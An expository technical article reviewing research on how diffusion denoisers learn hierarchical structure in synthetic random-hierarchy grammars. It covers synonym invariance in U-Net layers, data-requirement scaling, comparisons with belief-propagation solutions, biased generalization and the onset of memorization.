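A layer that just copies the tokens scores 0.69 at level 1, because a redraw among three synonyms leaves a third of the pairs unchanged. The same layer scores about 1.03 if every pair has to change. A modest drop below 1 is therefore not evidence of abstraction in this grammar. An encoder that builds up the hierarchy should score close to 0, and in deeper blocks it should do so at higher levels too.

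As the training set grew from about a hundred strings to a million, the deeper encoder blocks became less sensitive to synonyms, first at level 1, then at level 2, and so on upwards. With enough data, deeper blocks became insensitive to higher levels of synonyms. Favero and colleagues conclude that these blocks represent higher hidden symbols.

Under a full redraw, the score can't fall as ℓ rises, so the denoiser could not have lost sensitivity to level-2 synonyms before level-1 synonyms. But it could have lost both at once, as the classifiers of Cagnetta and colleagues did, so the gradual progress up the levels is a finding about the denoiser.

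Memorization is unlikely to explain this result. Each 32-token string has 3^16 (about 43 million) respellings at level 1 alone, so nearly every redrawn string is new to the network.

The low number of synonyms is more of a concern. By Cagnetta and colleagues' count, a linear unit may be able to ignore synonyms if m ≤ s + 1, and this grammar is exactly at that limit. The first encoder block is linear in this sense because it only adds up a contribution from each token in the pair before applying its nonlinear function. A unit with one weight for all first tokens and another for all second tokens satisfies the equations, but its value is the same for every pair. With random rules, such constant units are usually the only solutions, so the first block is unlikely to ignore synonyms and still distinguish other pairs. We should therefore expect full invariance to level-1 synonyms from the second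 block on, to level-2 synonyms from the third, and to level-4 synonyms only in the fifth.

### One level apart

Favero and colleagues plotted the share of invalid samples, 1 − A_ℓ, next to the sensitivities. Samples began to obey the level-ℓ rules at the same training-set size where the network became insensitive to level-(ℓ − 1) synonyms.

This offset makes sense if the network uses hidden symbols to apply the rules. A level-2 rule determines which level-1 symbols may stand side by side. In the 24-string grammar, a network that treats 01 and 10 as the same symbol can learn what may stand next to a 0 once, instead of separately for each spelling.

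At higher levels, recognizing symbols greatly reduces the number of cases a network must learn. Each level-4 symbol in the main grammar has 3^15 spellings, about 14 million. A network that can recognize the symbol behind any of them needs only a list of 48 valid pairs to apply the root's rule, whereas learning each spelling as a separate case would take far more examples than any of these training sets contained.

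The definitions force an order on both the accuracies and the sensitivities, but they don't force the two orders to match, so the match is stronger evidence than either order alone. It covers four pairs of levels, from A_2 with level-1 synonyms to A_5 with level-4 synonyms. Insensitivity at level 5 has no corresponding accuracy because there are no rules above the root, so nothing in the output requires a layer to hold the root alone.

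Still, this is a correlation across training sets of different sizes, and more data improves many things in a network at once. Favero and colleagues say the two changes happen "precisely" together, but they don't quantify the match. They also don't state the noise level for the sensitivity score, so the two measurements may concern different inputs. During generation the network has to make the two halves agree while many tokens are still wrong, and low sensitivity on clean strings would not guarantee that it recognizes the same symbols in noisy ones.

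### What the decoder puts back

In the decoder, sensitivity returns block by block towards the output. Favero and colleagues interpret this as the decoder reversing what the encoder did, with each block expanding hidden symbols into symbols one level lower.

Some recovery of this kind is unavoidable. Specifying a string in the main grammar takes about 53 bits: 4 for the root and 1.6 for each of the 31 rule choices. The two level-4 symbols account for fewer than 6 of these bits. If the deepest layer held only those symbols, the decoder could produce a valid string with the same two symbols at the top, but it could not identify which of the roughly 200 trillion such strings was the input. At low noise the correct output is almost exactly the input, so the other 47 bits have to reach the decoder by another route.

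In the earlier example of ?112, a skip connection can carry the 1 next to the blank, while the deepest layer carries the information that the other pair, 12, spells 1. The decoder needs both to identify the blank as 0.

Skip connections also make the decoder results harder to interpret. A decoder block that receives detail directly from an early encoder block will probably be sensitive to synonyms whatever else it computes. Sensitivity could therefore return because the decoder expands hidden symbols step by step, or because it mostly passes the copied detail along. The encoder receives no copied detail, so its loss of sensitivity is better evidence of abstraction.

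### The filters match the tree

The U-Net's design matches the structure of the data, which gives it a considerable advantage over a network without that match. Each filter covers exactly the positions that one hidden symbol produced, and each half of the network has as many blocks as the tree has levels. Convolution also applies the same weights at every position, just as the RHM applies the same rules at every position within a level. Favero and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that this weight sharing can reduce the data needed to learn the lowest-level rules by a factor of d, the length of the string. The network still has to learn which tuples are synonyms, but its design already groups tokens into tuples.

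Favero's thesis acknowledges that the filters mirror the tree and that this makes training more efficient. It argues that the match should not change how the required number of training strings scales, provided the network is deep and expressive enough. The paper similarly says its results should hold for other sufficiently expressive architectures, in particular those with at least 2L layers.

Both replies rely on the earlier work on classifiers. Tomasini and Wyart's experiments give them some support, since sensitivity to synonyms also fell in fully connected networks and standard image architectures. But those networks were classifiers too, and could discard spelling freely. The argument about training-set size also doesn't establish where in an unmatched denoiser the invariance would appear, or whether any single layer would show it clearly.

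The architecture can't fully explain the invariance, because the rules are random and the filters contain no information about which tuples are synonyms. The same U-Net remained sensitive when it was trained on too little data. Cagnetta and colleagues also used their balanced grammar to show that a matched classifier can fail completely. It seems that training produced the invariance and that the matched filters helped it appear in order, one level per block.

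A simple control would shift every string by one position, so that each filter in the first block covered the end of one tuple and the beginning of the next. If the deeper blocks still became insensitive to synonyms at about the same training-set sizes, the alignment of the filters with the tuples would matter much less. If this insensitivity disappeared but the samples remained valid, the network would be following the rules without it.

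### Testing whether the network uses the code

Favero and colleagues recorded activations but did not alter them, so their experiment does not show that the network relies on the invariant part of its activations when it denoises.

Because the U-Net's filters don't overlap, the left and right halves of the string meet only at the single position in the deepest layer, and skip connections don't cross from one half to the other. So if a model reliably generates matching halves, information about each half must pass through that position and affect the other half. The form of this information is still uncertain, since the decoder might use a faint trace of the spelling instead of the much larger signal for the hidden symbol.

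An intervention could separate the two. Suppose a U-Net trained on the 24-string grammar receives a string whose left pair is 01 and whose right pair is pure noise. The left pair spells 0, so the exact probabilities for the third token are 1/4 for 0, 1/4 for 1 and 1/2 for 2. The experimenter then replaces the first encoder block's output for the left pair with the output recorded for another pair. Only the next encoder block should receive the replacement, while the skip connection should still carry the original output.

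If the replacement comes from 10, which also spells 0, the prediction for the third token should stay the same. If it comes from 12, which spells 1, the probabilities should change to 1/2 for 0 and 1/4 each for 1 and 2. Belief propagation gives these exact values, so the experimenter can check both the size and the direction of the change.

This swap also transfers the faint trace of the spelling, so a second version replaces the block's output with its average over all spellings of a symbol, which removes any trace of the particular spelling. If the predictions for the other half remain accurate, the code for the hidden symbol is sufficient to make them. If they get much worse, the network was relying on spelling detail that the sensitivity score barely detected. In the 32-token grammar, the same procedure at the fourth encoder block would test the level-4 symbols, for which a stored list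 of spellings is least plausible.

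## Why learning to denoise can produce invariance

A denoiser receives corrupted strings, and its loss depends only on how well it restores the visible tokens, with no reference to hidden symbols. Yet the deep encoder layers of the U-Net stopped responding when one synonym was swapped for another. Favero and colleagues explain this with two facts about the data. Synonyms are interchangeable for part of the denoising task, and ordinary training strings contain enough statistical evidence to identify which tuples are synonyms.

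### One corrupted token

Favero and colleagues begin with very low noise, where only one token is wrong. Suppose noise has replaced the first token with a random symbol. The new symbol carries no information about the original, so the ideal output at that position is E[x₁(0) | x₂(0), …, x_d(0)], the best guess from the rest of the string.

In the RHM, this guess depends on only (s−1)·L symbols. The other tokens in the same tuple matter individually, because they limit which tuples are possible. The rest of the string affects the first token only through hidden symbols, namely the siblings of the level-1 symbol above it, the siblings of the level-2 symbol above that, and so on up the tree. The guess therefore depends on one token and four hidden symbols instead of 31 tokens in the 32-token grammar, and on ten symbols instead of 1,023 tokens in the 1,024-token grammar.

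Replacing any tuple that doesn't contain the corrupted token with a synonym therefore leaves the correct guess unchanged. A layer can discard the difference between synonyms without making this prediction worse, and the layers after it then have a much smaller function to learn.

The argument covers only part of what a denoiser does, because the network must still preserve the spelling in its output. With uniform noise, which these experiments used, it must also detect which token is wrong, whereas masking marks the position with a blank. At higher noise levels, damaged synonyms are no longer equivalent. Even at low noise, where invariance would help, a network could instead store a separate answer for every spelling. Whether it can learn the invariance depends on the amount of training data.

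### Grouping pairs by what they predict

A learner that doesn't know the rules can still find the synonyms by counting. In the 24-string grammar, take the left pair of each string and record how often each symbol follows it as the third token:

| Left pair | Third token 0 | Third token 1 | Third token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 12 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
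| 21 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 02 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The first two rows match because 01 and 10 both encode a hidden 0. The only valid level-1 pairs that start with 0 are 01 and 02, so the right-hand hidden symbol is 1 or 2 with equal probability. A hidden 1 starts with token 1 or 2, and a hidden 2 starts with token 2 or 0, so token 2 gets half of the total probability.

Sorting the six pairs by their rows produces three groups, one for each hidden symbol. The learner doesn't know the symbols' names, but it doesn't need them to denoise. It can now replace each pair with its group's label and, in a taller tree, repeat the procedure on tuples of labels. Favero and colleagues compare this to word2vec, an older method that represents each word by the words that tend to appear near it.

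In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) call each row a context vector. Synonyms share a context vector because, once the hidden symbol is fixed, the choice of spelling does not affect the rest of the string. The paper illustrates this with another grammar that has the same parameters as ours but different rules. From 500 sampled strings, the researchers estimated the context vectors accurately enough for a clustering algorithm to find the groups of synonyms.

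If two hidden symbols happen to have the same context vector, the procedure wrongly merges them. Korchinski and colleagues point out that it also can't recover the root, because there is no context outside the string. In the 24-string grammar, a learner can discover from unlabelled strings that the hidden pairs 01 and 10 are both valid, but not that they share a root, however many strings it sees.

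Small samples can also make synonyms appear to have nothing in common. Suppose 01 and 10 are synonyms, but the only training strings that start with 01 are 0112 and 0102, and the only ones that start with 10 are 1021 and 1020. The estimated context vectors are then (1/2, 1/2, 0) for 01 and (0, 0, 1) for 10.

### How much data the grouping needs

To estimate the required amount of data, we can compare the size of the real differences between context vectors with the size of these sampling errors. The relevant quantity is the correlation between the first token and a tuple elsewhere in the string:

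C(μ, ν) = P[x₁ = μ, tuple = ν] − P[x₁ = μ] · P[tuple = ν]

This is the frequency of the tuple multiplied by the difference between the context vector and the token's overall frequency. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) calculated its typical size for visible tuples in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, and Favero and colleagues extended the calculation to tuples of hidden symbols.

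Let ℓ be the level of the lowest symbol above both the first token and the tuple. The tuple consists of level-(ℓ−2) symbols and identifies one symbol at level ℓ−1. For ℓ = 2, it is a visible tuple next to the one containing the first token.

A rough count gives the same result. The tuple identifies a level-(ℓ−1) symbol. About m of the level-ℓ rules place this symbol in the right position, and each of those rules also fixes a sibling above the first token. Getting from the sibling down to the token takes ℓ−1 more choices, each among m rules. That makes about m^ℓ equally likely routes, each ending at one of v possible tokens.

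If the routes ended at random, each token would receive m^ℓ/v of them on average, with fluctuations of about the square root of that number. The probability of a token would then differ from 1/v by about (v·m^ℓ)^(−1/2). Multiplying by the tuple's frequency, 1/(vm), gives

correlation size ≈ (v³ · m^(ℓ+2))^(−1/2)

Sampling noise is easier to estimate. A particular token and a particular tuple occur together with probability of about 1/(v²m). If we measure that probability from P training strings, the random error is about

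sampling noise ≈ (v² · m · P)^(−1/2)

The correlation becomes detectable when the two are equal, which happens at

P_ℓ ≈ v · m^(ℓ+1), for ℓ of 2 or more

The full formula in Favero's thesis also has a factor of 1/(1−f), where f is the share of possible tuples that the rules use. As f approaches 1, nearly every string becomes valid, the correlations vanish, and the amount of data required goes to infinity. In the 32-token grammar, f is 3/16, so the factor is only 1.23.

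A learner with P_ℓ strings can recover the level-(ℓ−1) symbols, which it needs to apply the level-ℓ rules. This would explain why the U-Net's samples began to obey the rules of one level at the same time as its encoder became insensitive to synonyms one level below. Favero and colleagues assume this link between detectable correlations and learned rules, and then test it.

The level-1 rules are a separate case. Visible tuples have no parts that the network could have grouped earlier, so it can only memorize which ones are valid. There are vm of them, and the requirement is about vm strings. For the 32-token grammar, with v = 16 and m = 3, the estimates without the extra factor are:

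| Rules at level | Formula | Training strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | vm | 48 |
| 2 | vm³ | 432 |
| 3 | vm⁴ | 1,296 |
| 4 | vm⁵ | 3,888 |
| 5 | vm⁶ | 11,664 |

These numbers show how the thresholds grow from level to level, but the argument does not determine a constant factor, so the real thresholds may be several times higher.

The growth is polynomial in the length of the string. Since d = s^L, we can write m^L as d^(log m / log s), and the requirement for the whole grammar becomes

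P_L ≈ v · m · d^(log m / log s)

For the 32-token grammar, the exponent is about 1.58, so doubling the string length, which adds one level to the tree, triples the data requirement. Cagnetta and Wyart contrast this with a learner that counts how often each complete context occurs, as an n-gram language model does. Its training set must contain every context, and the number of contexts grows exponentially with length.

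Polynomial growth can still require an enormous training set. For the 1,024-token grammar, with v = 32 and m = 8, the exponent is 3 and the formula gives 2^38 strings, or about 275 billion.

### Why each level costs more than the last

Korchinski and colleagues attribute the rising data requirement to the distance between a tuple and what the network has to predict. Each rule on the path between them averages over m choices that the network hasn't resolved, which multiplies the requirement by m. A denoiser always predicts visible tokens, so the path is longer for higher tuples.

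The same reasoning explains a difference between denoisers and the classifiers of Cagnetta and colleagues. A classifier predicts the root, so the visible tuples are farthest from its target and the level-1 symbols are the hardest to find. A training set large enough to find them is more than enough for every later step, so the classifiers became invariant at all levels at about the same training-set size. The U-Net needed more data for each successive level.

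If distance determines how much data is needed, a learner should need less data when it predicts the hidden symbols it has already found instead of the visible tokens, because the path then has the same length at every level. Korchinski and colleagues proved that a clustering algorithm of this type recovers all the hidden symbols below the root from about vm³ strings, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that all valid tuples are about equally common, that different hidden symbols have sufficiently different context vectors, and that the clustering step tolerates small errors. In the 1,024-token grammar, vm³ is 16,384, compared with 275 billion for the denoiser.

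Further experiments tested the prediction in grammars with other parameters. For the clustering algorithm, with L = 5, the requirement grew as m to the power 3.1 ± 0.3. For a neural network that learned to predict its own codes, with L = 4, the fitted power was 2.9. These results are also useful evidence about denoisers, because changing the target changed the requirement as the path-length argument predicts.

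### Tests of the explanation

Favero and colleagues tested the formula on diffusion models with L = 2. For different numbers of synonyms, m, they measured the training-set size at which more than half of the generated strings obeyed the top-level rules. This threshold grew roughly as m³, as predicted, and it also did so with cut-offs other than a half.

With only two levels, however, this test can't distinguish the explanation from a close alternative. Cagnetta and Wyart originally estimated a requirement of v·m^(2ℓ−1) for a learner that relies on correlations with visible tuples at every distance. At ℓ = 2, this also equals vm³. The two formulas differ from the third level up, where the older one multiplies the requirement by m² per level instead of m. In the 32-token grammar, that is a factor of nine instead of three. The U-Net's accuracies there followed the factor of three, which suggests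 it was using correlations with hidden symbols it had already found, although this comparison rests on one value of m.

They also checked that the grouping itself is possible with this much data. For each value of a tuple, they estimated a context vector by averaging the one-hot codes of the nearest visible token over the training set. They then grouped these vectors with k-means, which sorts points around a chosen number of centres. The number of strings this clustering needed grew as m³ for L = 2 and as m⁴ for L = 3.

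A second version used all the tokens in the nearest visible tuple instead of just one. Its threshold grew in the same way but with a different constant, and the U-Net's threshold at L = 2 was closer to this version's. Favero and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses a broader context. The agreement shows that the data contain the information at about the point where the U-Net succeeds, though a network could use that information without anything resembling k-means.

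To connect the counting argument with actual training, they analysed one step of gradient descent in a very simple model. The model has a single layer of weights and predicts a token from the tuple next to it. It starts out by predicting the token's overall frequency, whatever the tuple. After one step with learning rate η, the weight from tuple ν to token μ is

log P̂[μ] + η · Ĉ(μ, ν)

where P̂ and Ĉ are the frequency and correlation measured in the training set. In the 24-string grammar with unlimited data, the step changes the weights from the pair 01 to tokens 0, 1 and 2 by −η/72, −η/72 and +η/36. The weights from 10 change by exactly the same amounts. With finite data they differ by the sampling noise, which becomes small compared with the correlation when P is well above vm³/(1−f).

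This calculation makes the task easier by giving every tuple its own input unit. The model is therefore given the tuple boundaries and can adjust its weights for 01 without affecting those for 02, which the first filter of a U-Net can't do. It also covers only the level-1 symbols, in clean data, with one layer and one step.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained deeper networks on almost exactly the low-noise task, predicting the blanked-out last token of each RHM string. In a convolutional network whose filters matched a four-level tree, they compared the effect of changing the rule below a hidden symbol with the effect of replacing the symbol itself. As the training set grew, the ratio of the first effect to the second fell from about 1 to about 0, at about the same training set sizes at which the prediction error dropped. So a network trained only to fill in one visible token still learns to ignore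 synonym changes elsewhere in the string.

Their transformers, which have no filters aligned with the tree, also improved in steps on strings with L = 3. When the researchers limited the context to the nearest few tokens, the improvement stopped at the corresponding step.

The idea was also tested on real text, using Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles as sequences of characters. In the Shakespeare text, the correlation between two characters decayed with distance t roughly as t^(−1.4), so doubling the distance at which correlations are detectable should take about seven times as much data. The amount of data at which a transformer with a limited context stopped improving followed this prediction. This result supports comparing correlations with sampling noise, but it doesn't establish that the transformers had hidden variables for phrases.

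None of these tests proves that gradient descent finds the hierarchy in a deep network. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, prove this for classification, using a convolutional network whose layers match the tree and are trained one at a time. Under mild conditions on the grammar, the network learns to predict the root from about m^L examples, up to a small correction in the exponent. The layers don't recover the exact rules, which is generally impossible from labels alone, but they learn substitutes good enough for the next layer to build on.

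Their network trains on clean, labeled strings, one layer at a time, whereas a U-Net trains all its layers together on noisy, unlabeled strings. For denoising, the link between the correlations and what gradient descent learns in a deep network remains an argument backed by experiments.

### Abstraction learned from surface correlations

If this explanation is right, surface statistics and hidden variables are less opposed than the two hypotheses about a denoiser's activations suggest. Both 01 and 10 are followed by a 2 half the time, which is a surface statistic. A network that treats the two pairs alike for this reason has learned a variable that is the same for both spellings, using only regularities among visible tokens.

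A denoiser that learned from local correlations may still have learned abstractions. Testing for them requires examining what its layers retain after training, and the results can differ by level of abstraction.

The classifiers' failure on the balanced grammar of Cagnetta and colleagues showed that the dependence on correlations also limits learning. In the smallest case of that grammar, with two symbols and two rules per symbol, the task reduces to parity, or deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Gradient-based methods can't learn parity efficiently for long strings.

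Denoisers can face a similar problem. Take all 32-bit strings with an even number of 1s. They fit a binary tree in which each hidden symbol records whether the bits below it contain an even or odd number of 1s, and the root is always "even". If one bit is blank, the other 31 determine it, and belief propagation finds the answer easily. But any 31 of the bits, taken together, are completely random. A pair of bits therefore carries no information about a third bit elsewhere, so all context vectors are identical and give no basis for grouping pairs.

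Ordinary RHM grammars avoid this because their rules are random. By chance, some tokens appear more often below one hidden symbol than below another, and the network learns from these small imbalances. Hierarchical structure makes data learnable in this way only if it is detectable in the statistics of small groups of tokens.

### When the tree changes from sentence to sentence

In the RHM, every tuple has the same length and begins at a predictable position. English phrases vary in length and position, so a learner has to find them as well as group them. For example, in a sentence that starts "The complex houses", the third word could be the main verb or a noun that ends a phrase.

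Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) studied a grammar with this difficulty in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*. They trained networks on strings labelled with their root symbols, then had them predict the roots of new strings. Because this task is classification rather than denoising, the results are evidence about whether the correlation mechanism still works without fixed boundaries, but they don't show whether a diffusion model would use it.

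Each hidden symbol in the grammar has m₂ rules that produce two symbols and m₃ rules that produce three. With L = 3, strings have between 8 and 27 tokens, and many trees can produce strings of the same length. Ambiguity arises because one symbol may produce abc while another produces ab, so an ab in the string may be a complete pair or part of a triple.

Parley and colleagues designed an algorithm that recovers the rules from correlations with the label:

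1. Measure the correlation between the label and every pair of adjacent tokens, averaged over all positions. With a large vocabulary, pairs produced by a single rule have much stronger correlations than accidental neighbours, so discard the weak ones.
2. Group the remaining pairs by their pattern of correlations, with one group per parent symbol.
3. For each triple, subtract the correlation that comes from the pairs inside it, then assign the triple to the group it matches best.
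4. Mark every stretch of the string that these rules could have produced, treat the marks as new symbols, and repeat one level up.

Some of the marks in the last step are wrong, because unrelated neighbours can look like a valid pair. Parley and colleagues prove that the effect of these false marks becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows, and that exact correlations are then enough to recover the rules. Comparing the correlations with sampling noise gives the data requirement

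P ≈ (2/p₂²)^(L−1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1)

where p₂ is the probability that a symbol uses a two-symbol rule. In their experiments p₂ was 1/2, so each further level multiplies the requirement by 8·m₂. The factor m₃ comes from the three-symbol rules that produce visible tokens. These are the hardest rules to learn, because they are numerous, each one is rare, and they are farthest from the label. As in the fixed-tree grammar, the growth is polynomial in the typical length of a string.

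Deep networks are conjectured to need the same amount of data. Parley and colleagues tested this by varying the vocabulary size v and the share f of possible pairs and triples that the rules use. Their convolutional networks had filters four positions wide, enough to cover either kind of rule, but were not told where each tuple began. At low ambiguity, with f = 1/v, the formula predicts that the amount of training data needed grows as v². At f = 1/4 with three levels, it predicts growth as v⁵. In both cases, the learning curves for different vocabulary sizes coincided once the researchers divided the training-set size by the prediction.

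At f = 0.6 and 0.8, with two levels, many strings have more than one possible root, so no classifier can be right every time. In these cases, the networks' error levelled off at the theoretical minimum.

They also trained a transformer and a specialised network with separate filters for pairs and triples. At low ambiguity, both followed the same v² growth as the convolutional network. With three levels, the specialised network needed far less data than the transformer, and the convolutional network fell in between. Building knowledge of the tree into the architecture reduced the amount of data needed without changing how that amount grew. This partly supports the claim that the U-Net's matched filters are a convenience rather than the source of its abstractions, although the experiments compare data requirements and provide little direct evidence about activations.

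The grammar is still simpler than English. Every branch has the same depth, so a phrase can't contain another phrase of the same kind, the way an English clause can contain another clause. Parley and colleagues also don't know how a convolutional network keeps track of which stretches are adjacent, which their algorithm does explicitly. They leave next-token prediction to future work. A denoiser would also have to find the boundaries while some of the tokens are wrong.

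## Comparing denoisers with exact solutions

The synonym test examines what a network's layers retain, but we can also examine the function that the network computes. On tree-generated data, belief propagation gives the ideal output for any noisy string, so we can measure the gap between a trained denoiser's output and the ideal one. A gap of the same size could occur because the denoiser lacks the top-level rule or because it has every rule slightly wrong.

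In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) tested which rules a network uses by comparing its outputs with a series of exact solutions. Each solution ignores the rules above a chosen level. If the network's outputs are closest to the solution that ignores the top rule, the network is probably not using that rule either.

### Cutting the tree at a chosen level

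Suppose we cut the tree at level j. Each level-j symbol still generates its block of s^j tokens by the usual rules. It depends on the root but no longer on its neighbours.

For a tree with two branches per symbol, write M(a → bc) for the probability that symbol a generates the pair bc. Summing over c gives the probability that a's left child is b, and summing over b gives the probability that its right child is c. These sums form one matrix for left branches and one for right branches. Multiplying the matrices along the path from the root to a level-j symbol gives that symbol's probabilities for each root. The cut model draws every level-j symbol independently from these probabilities. In the 24-string grammar, a root of 0 normally generates 01 or 10. After a cut at level 1, it generates 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often.

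Belief propagation works on the cut tree too. Its result, which we can call the level-j denoiser, is ideal for data from the cut model but imperfect for the original data. The level-L denoiser is the exact one, and the level-0 denoiser treats the tokens as independent once the root is fixed. (Garnier-Brun and colleagues count from the root, so their BP₀ is the exact solution.)

For the noisy string ?112, the three denoisers of the 24-string grammar give the blank these probabilities:

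| Denoiser | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (exact) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Level 0 | 2/7 | 11/28 | 9/28 |

The level-1 denoiser rules out 11, which is not a valid pair, but gives the wrong token the higher probability. The right-hand pair limits the root to 0 or 1. Both roots can have a 1 on the left, but only root 0 can have a 0 there, so the denoiser assigns 21 twice the probability of 01. It lacks the rule that forbids two adjacent 1s at level 1.

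Researchers compare a network's probabilities q with a solution's probabilities p using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all symbols. It is 0 if p and q are equal and grows as they differ more. A network that gives probabilities of 1/3, 0 and 2/3 here would have a divergence of 0 from the level-1 denoiser and of log 3, about 1.1, from the exact one.

### Which solution a transformer approaches

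*Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to a diffusion model. A four-level binary tree generates strings of 16 symbols from a vocabulary of six. Each symbol has four rules, which makes about 6.4 billion valid strings. Unlike the RHM, this grammar uses the same rules at every level and gives them unequal probabilities.

The researchers one-hot encoded each symbol and added Gaussian noise to the resulting 96 numbers, with 500 noise levels. Their denoiser was an eight-layer transformer, in which every position can draw information from every other position, with weights that depend on the input. The transformer therefore doesn't group neighbouring tokens in advance, whereas the U-Net's filters did. It outputs a probability for each symbol at each position, so its predictions can be compared directly with those of belief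 propagation.

The comparison is informative only at some noise levels. When t is above about half of T, the input contains almost no signal and all the solutions return the overall symbol frequencies. When t is below about 8% of T, the solutions also agree, because rounding each position to the nearest symbol is enough. They differ most at about 15% of T, so the researchers compared networks and solutions there, using 3,000 strings with five draws of noise each.

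As training progressed, the transformer approached the solutions in order, from those that use only low-level rules to those that use higher ones. How far it got depended on the size of the training set. With 5,000 strings, it best matched the level-2 denoiser. With 12,000, it best matched the level-3 denoiser, which lacks only the root's rule. With 70,000, it came close to the exact solution.

Favero and colleagues scored strings generated by their U-Net and found the same order, with networks in both studies learning from level 1 upwards. The two papers use "coarse" differently, which can hide this agreement. Garnier-Brun and colleagues call the rules within small blocks "coarse", because a heavily cut tree retains them, and call long-range features "fine". In work on images, "coarse" usually refers to the overall layout and "fine" to local detail. Favero and colleagues use "coarse" in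 a similar way when they compare their U-Net to the renormalization group, a method in physics that replaces local detail with coarse-grained variables.

The amount of training data is also consistent with the RHM formula. With this grammar's parameters and the factor 1/(1−f), which is 3 here, the formula gives about 4,600 strings for the level-3 rules and 18,400 for the level-4 rules. The network was trained on 12,000 strings, which is between these values, and it best matched the level-3 denoiser. This is only a rough check because the formula doesn't fix the constant and assumes equally likely rules.

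A best match is also a weaker finding than an exact match. The transitions between levels were gradual, and the comparison included only five solutions. If rule probabilities are unequal, for example, a network could learn the common rules at level 4 before the rare ones at level 3, and none of the five solutions represents that mixture.

### Generalization that favours the training data

After the network trained on 12,000 strings most closely matched the level-3 denoiser, it continued to improve towards the exact solution. But two networks trained on separate sets of strings now began to produce different outputs for the same noisy input. Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this phase biased generalization. The network still improves on new data, while the strings it generates become unusually similar to its own training strings.

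The 24-string grammar shows how both can happen at once. If the input is ??12, the original could be 0112, 0212, 1012 or 2012, so the exact probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 as the first token are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Suppose network A's training set lacks 2012 and network B's lacks 1012, but each contains the other three strings once. Both networks start by giving each token a probability of 1/3, and we stop training when their probabilities are halfway to the frequencies in their own training sets. The test loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct token in new strings.

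| | 0 | 1 | 2 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks at the start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.10 |
| Network A, halfway | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Network B, halfway | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1.07 |
| Exact | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.04 |

Both networks have improved because both now predict that 0 is the most likely token. Their predictions have also diverged, as each network has moved closer to fitting its own training set. If each fit its training set exactly, it would assign zero probability to a token that does occur, and the test loss would be infinite.

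In the experiment, the generated strings showed the same bias. Garnier-Brun and colleagues generated 50,000 strings at each checkpoint, a saved state of the network during training, and measured how similar each string was to its closest training string. They did the same for fresh strings from the grammar. The two distributions of similarity were closest well before the test loss reached its minimum, and then the generated strings became too similar to the training set. The researchers also added noise to strings and had the network remove it. At the test-loss minimum, the network recovered training strings more often than new ones, but at the earlier checkpoint it recovered both equally well.

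The proposed explanation relies on networks learning the lower levels first. The training set determines these levels well, so networks trained on separate data learn the same function. The data are too sparse to determine the next level, so each network approximates it from its own training strings. This fits the finding that the biased phase was wider with 5,000 strings and negligible with 70,000.

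But learning in stages can't be the whole cause. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found the same bias in a model that has no neural network and just picks a training string and changes some of its symbols at random. As they reduced the rate of changes, the test loss kept falling after the samples had become too close to the training data. Staged learning may determine when the bias appears in a trained network, but finding the bias doesn't show that the network learned in stages.

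They also found the drift in models trained on photographs. They trained 15 U-Nets on separate sets of 1,024 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. They started each pair of models from the same noise, used the same random numbers throughout, and measured the distance between the resulting images. Averaged over all 105 pairs, the images were most alike after about 620 passes through the training data. The test loss reached its minimum at about 1,330 passes, by which time some of the paired faces differed visibly and resembled training images. Fewer than one in a thousand generated images counted as copies by the usual criterion, which requires the nearest training image to be less than a third as far away as the second nearest. No exact denoiser exists for faces, so this experiment can't show which structure the networks had learned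 when the drift began.

### Memorization time and partly learned grammars

With enough training, a large network overcomes its inductive bias and copies its training data. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) measured when copying starts in image models with about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs from CIFAR-10. The training and validation losses fell together at first, then separated as copies began to appear. The number of training steps before this point grew in proportion to the number of training images. The same relationship between training steps and dataset size held for a masked diffusion model trained on text.

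Their explanation uses a simplified model, kernel regression, in which a network learns different components of the ideal output at different speeds. The time needed to learn the component shared by all samples from the distribution doesn't depend on the number of training examples, P. Memorization requires a separate pull towards each training example, and each pull has only 1/P of the total weight, so it takes about P times as long to learn. A larger training set therefore gives the network more time to learn the general structure before it starts memorizing.

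A model has to learn the rules within this interval, before it starts copying its training data. On an RHM with L = 3, v = 16 and m = 4, learning all the rules takes about 4,096 training strings. A U-Net trained on 256 strings generated valid strings only once it was copying. When trained on 16,384 strings, it generated new valid strings before it started copying.

Favero and colleagues also trained a U-Net on 1,024 strings from the 32-token grammar, though learning the grammar takes about 10,000. The model's errors on the lower-level rules fell one level after another. Its errors at levels 4 and 5 fell only when it began to copy training strings, so the globally valid strings it produced were copies and don't show that it had learned the top-level rules.

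Two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings gave similar outputs until copying began, as did two image models trained on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces. This seems to conflict with the drift that Garnier-Brun and colleagues observed before the test-loss minimum. Part of the difference may come from the marker each group used. Training and validation losses can separate while the validation loss is still falling, so a drift that starts at the separation can precede the minimum. Averaging over 105 pairs of networks can also reveal a smaller drift than comparing a single pair.

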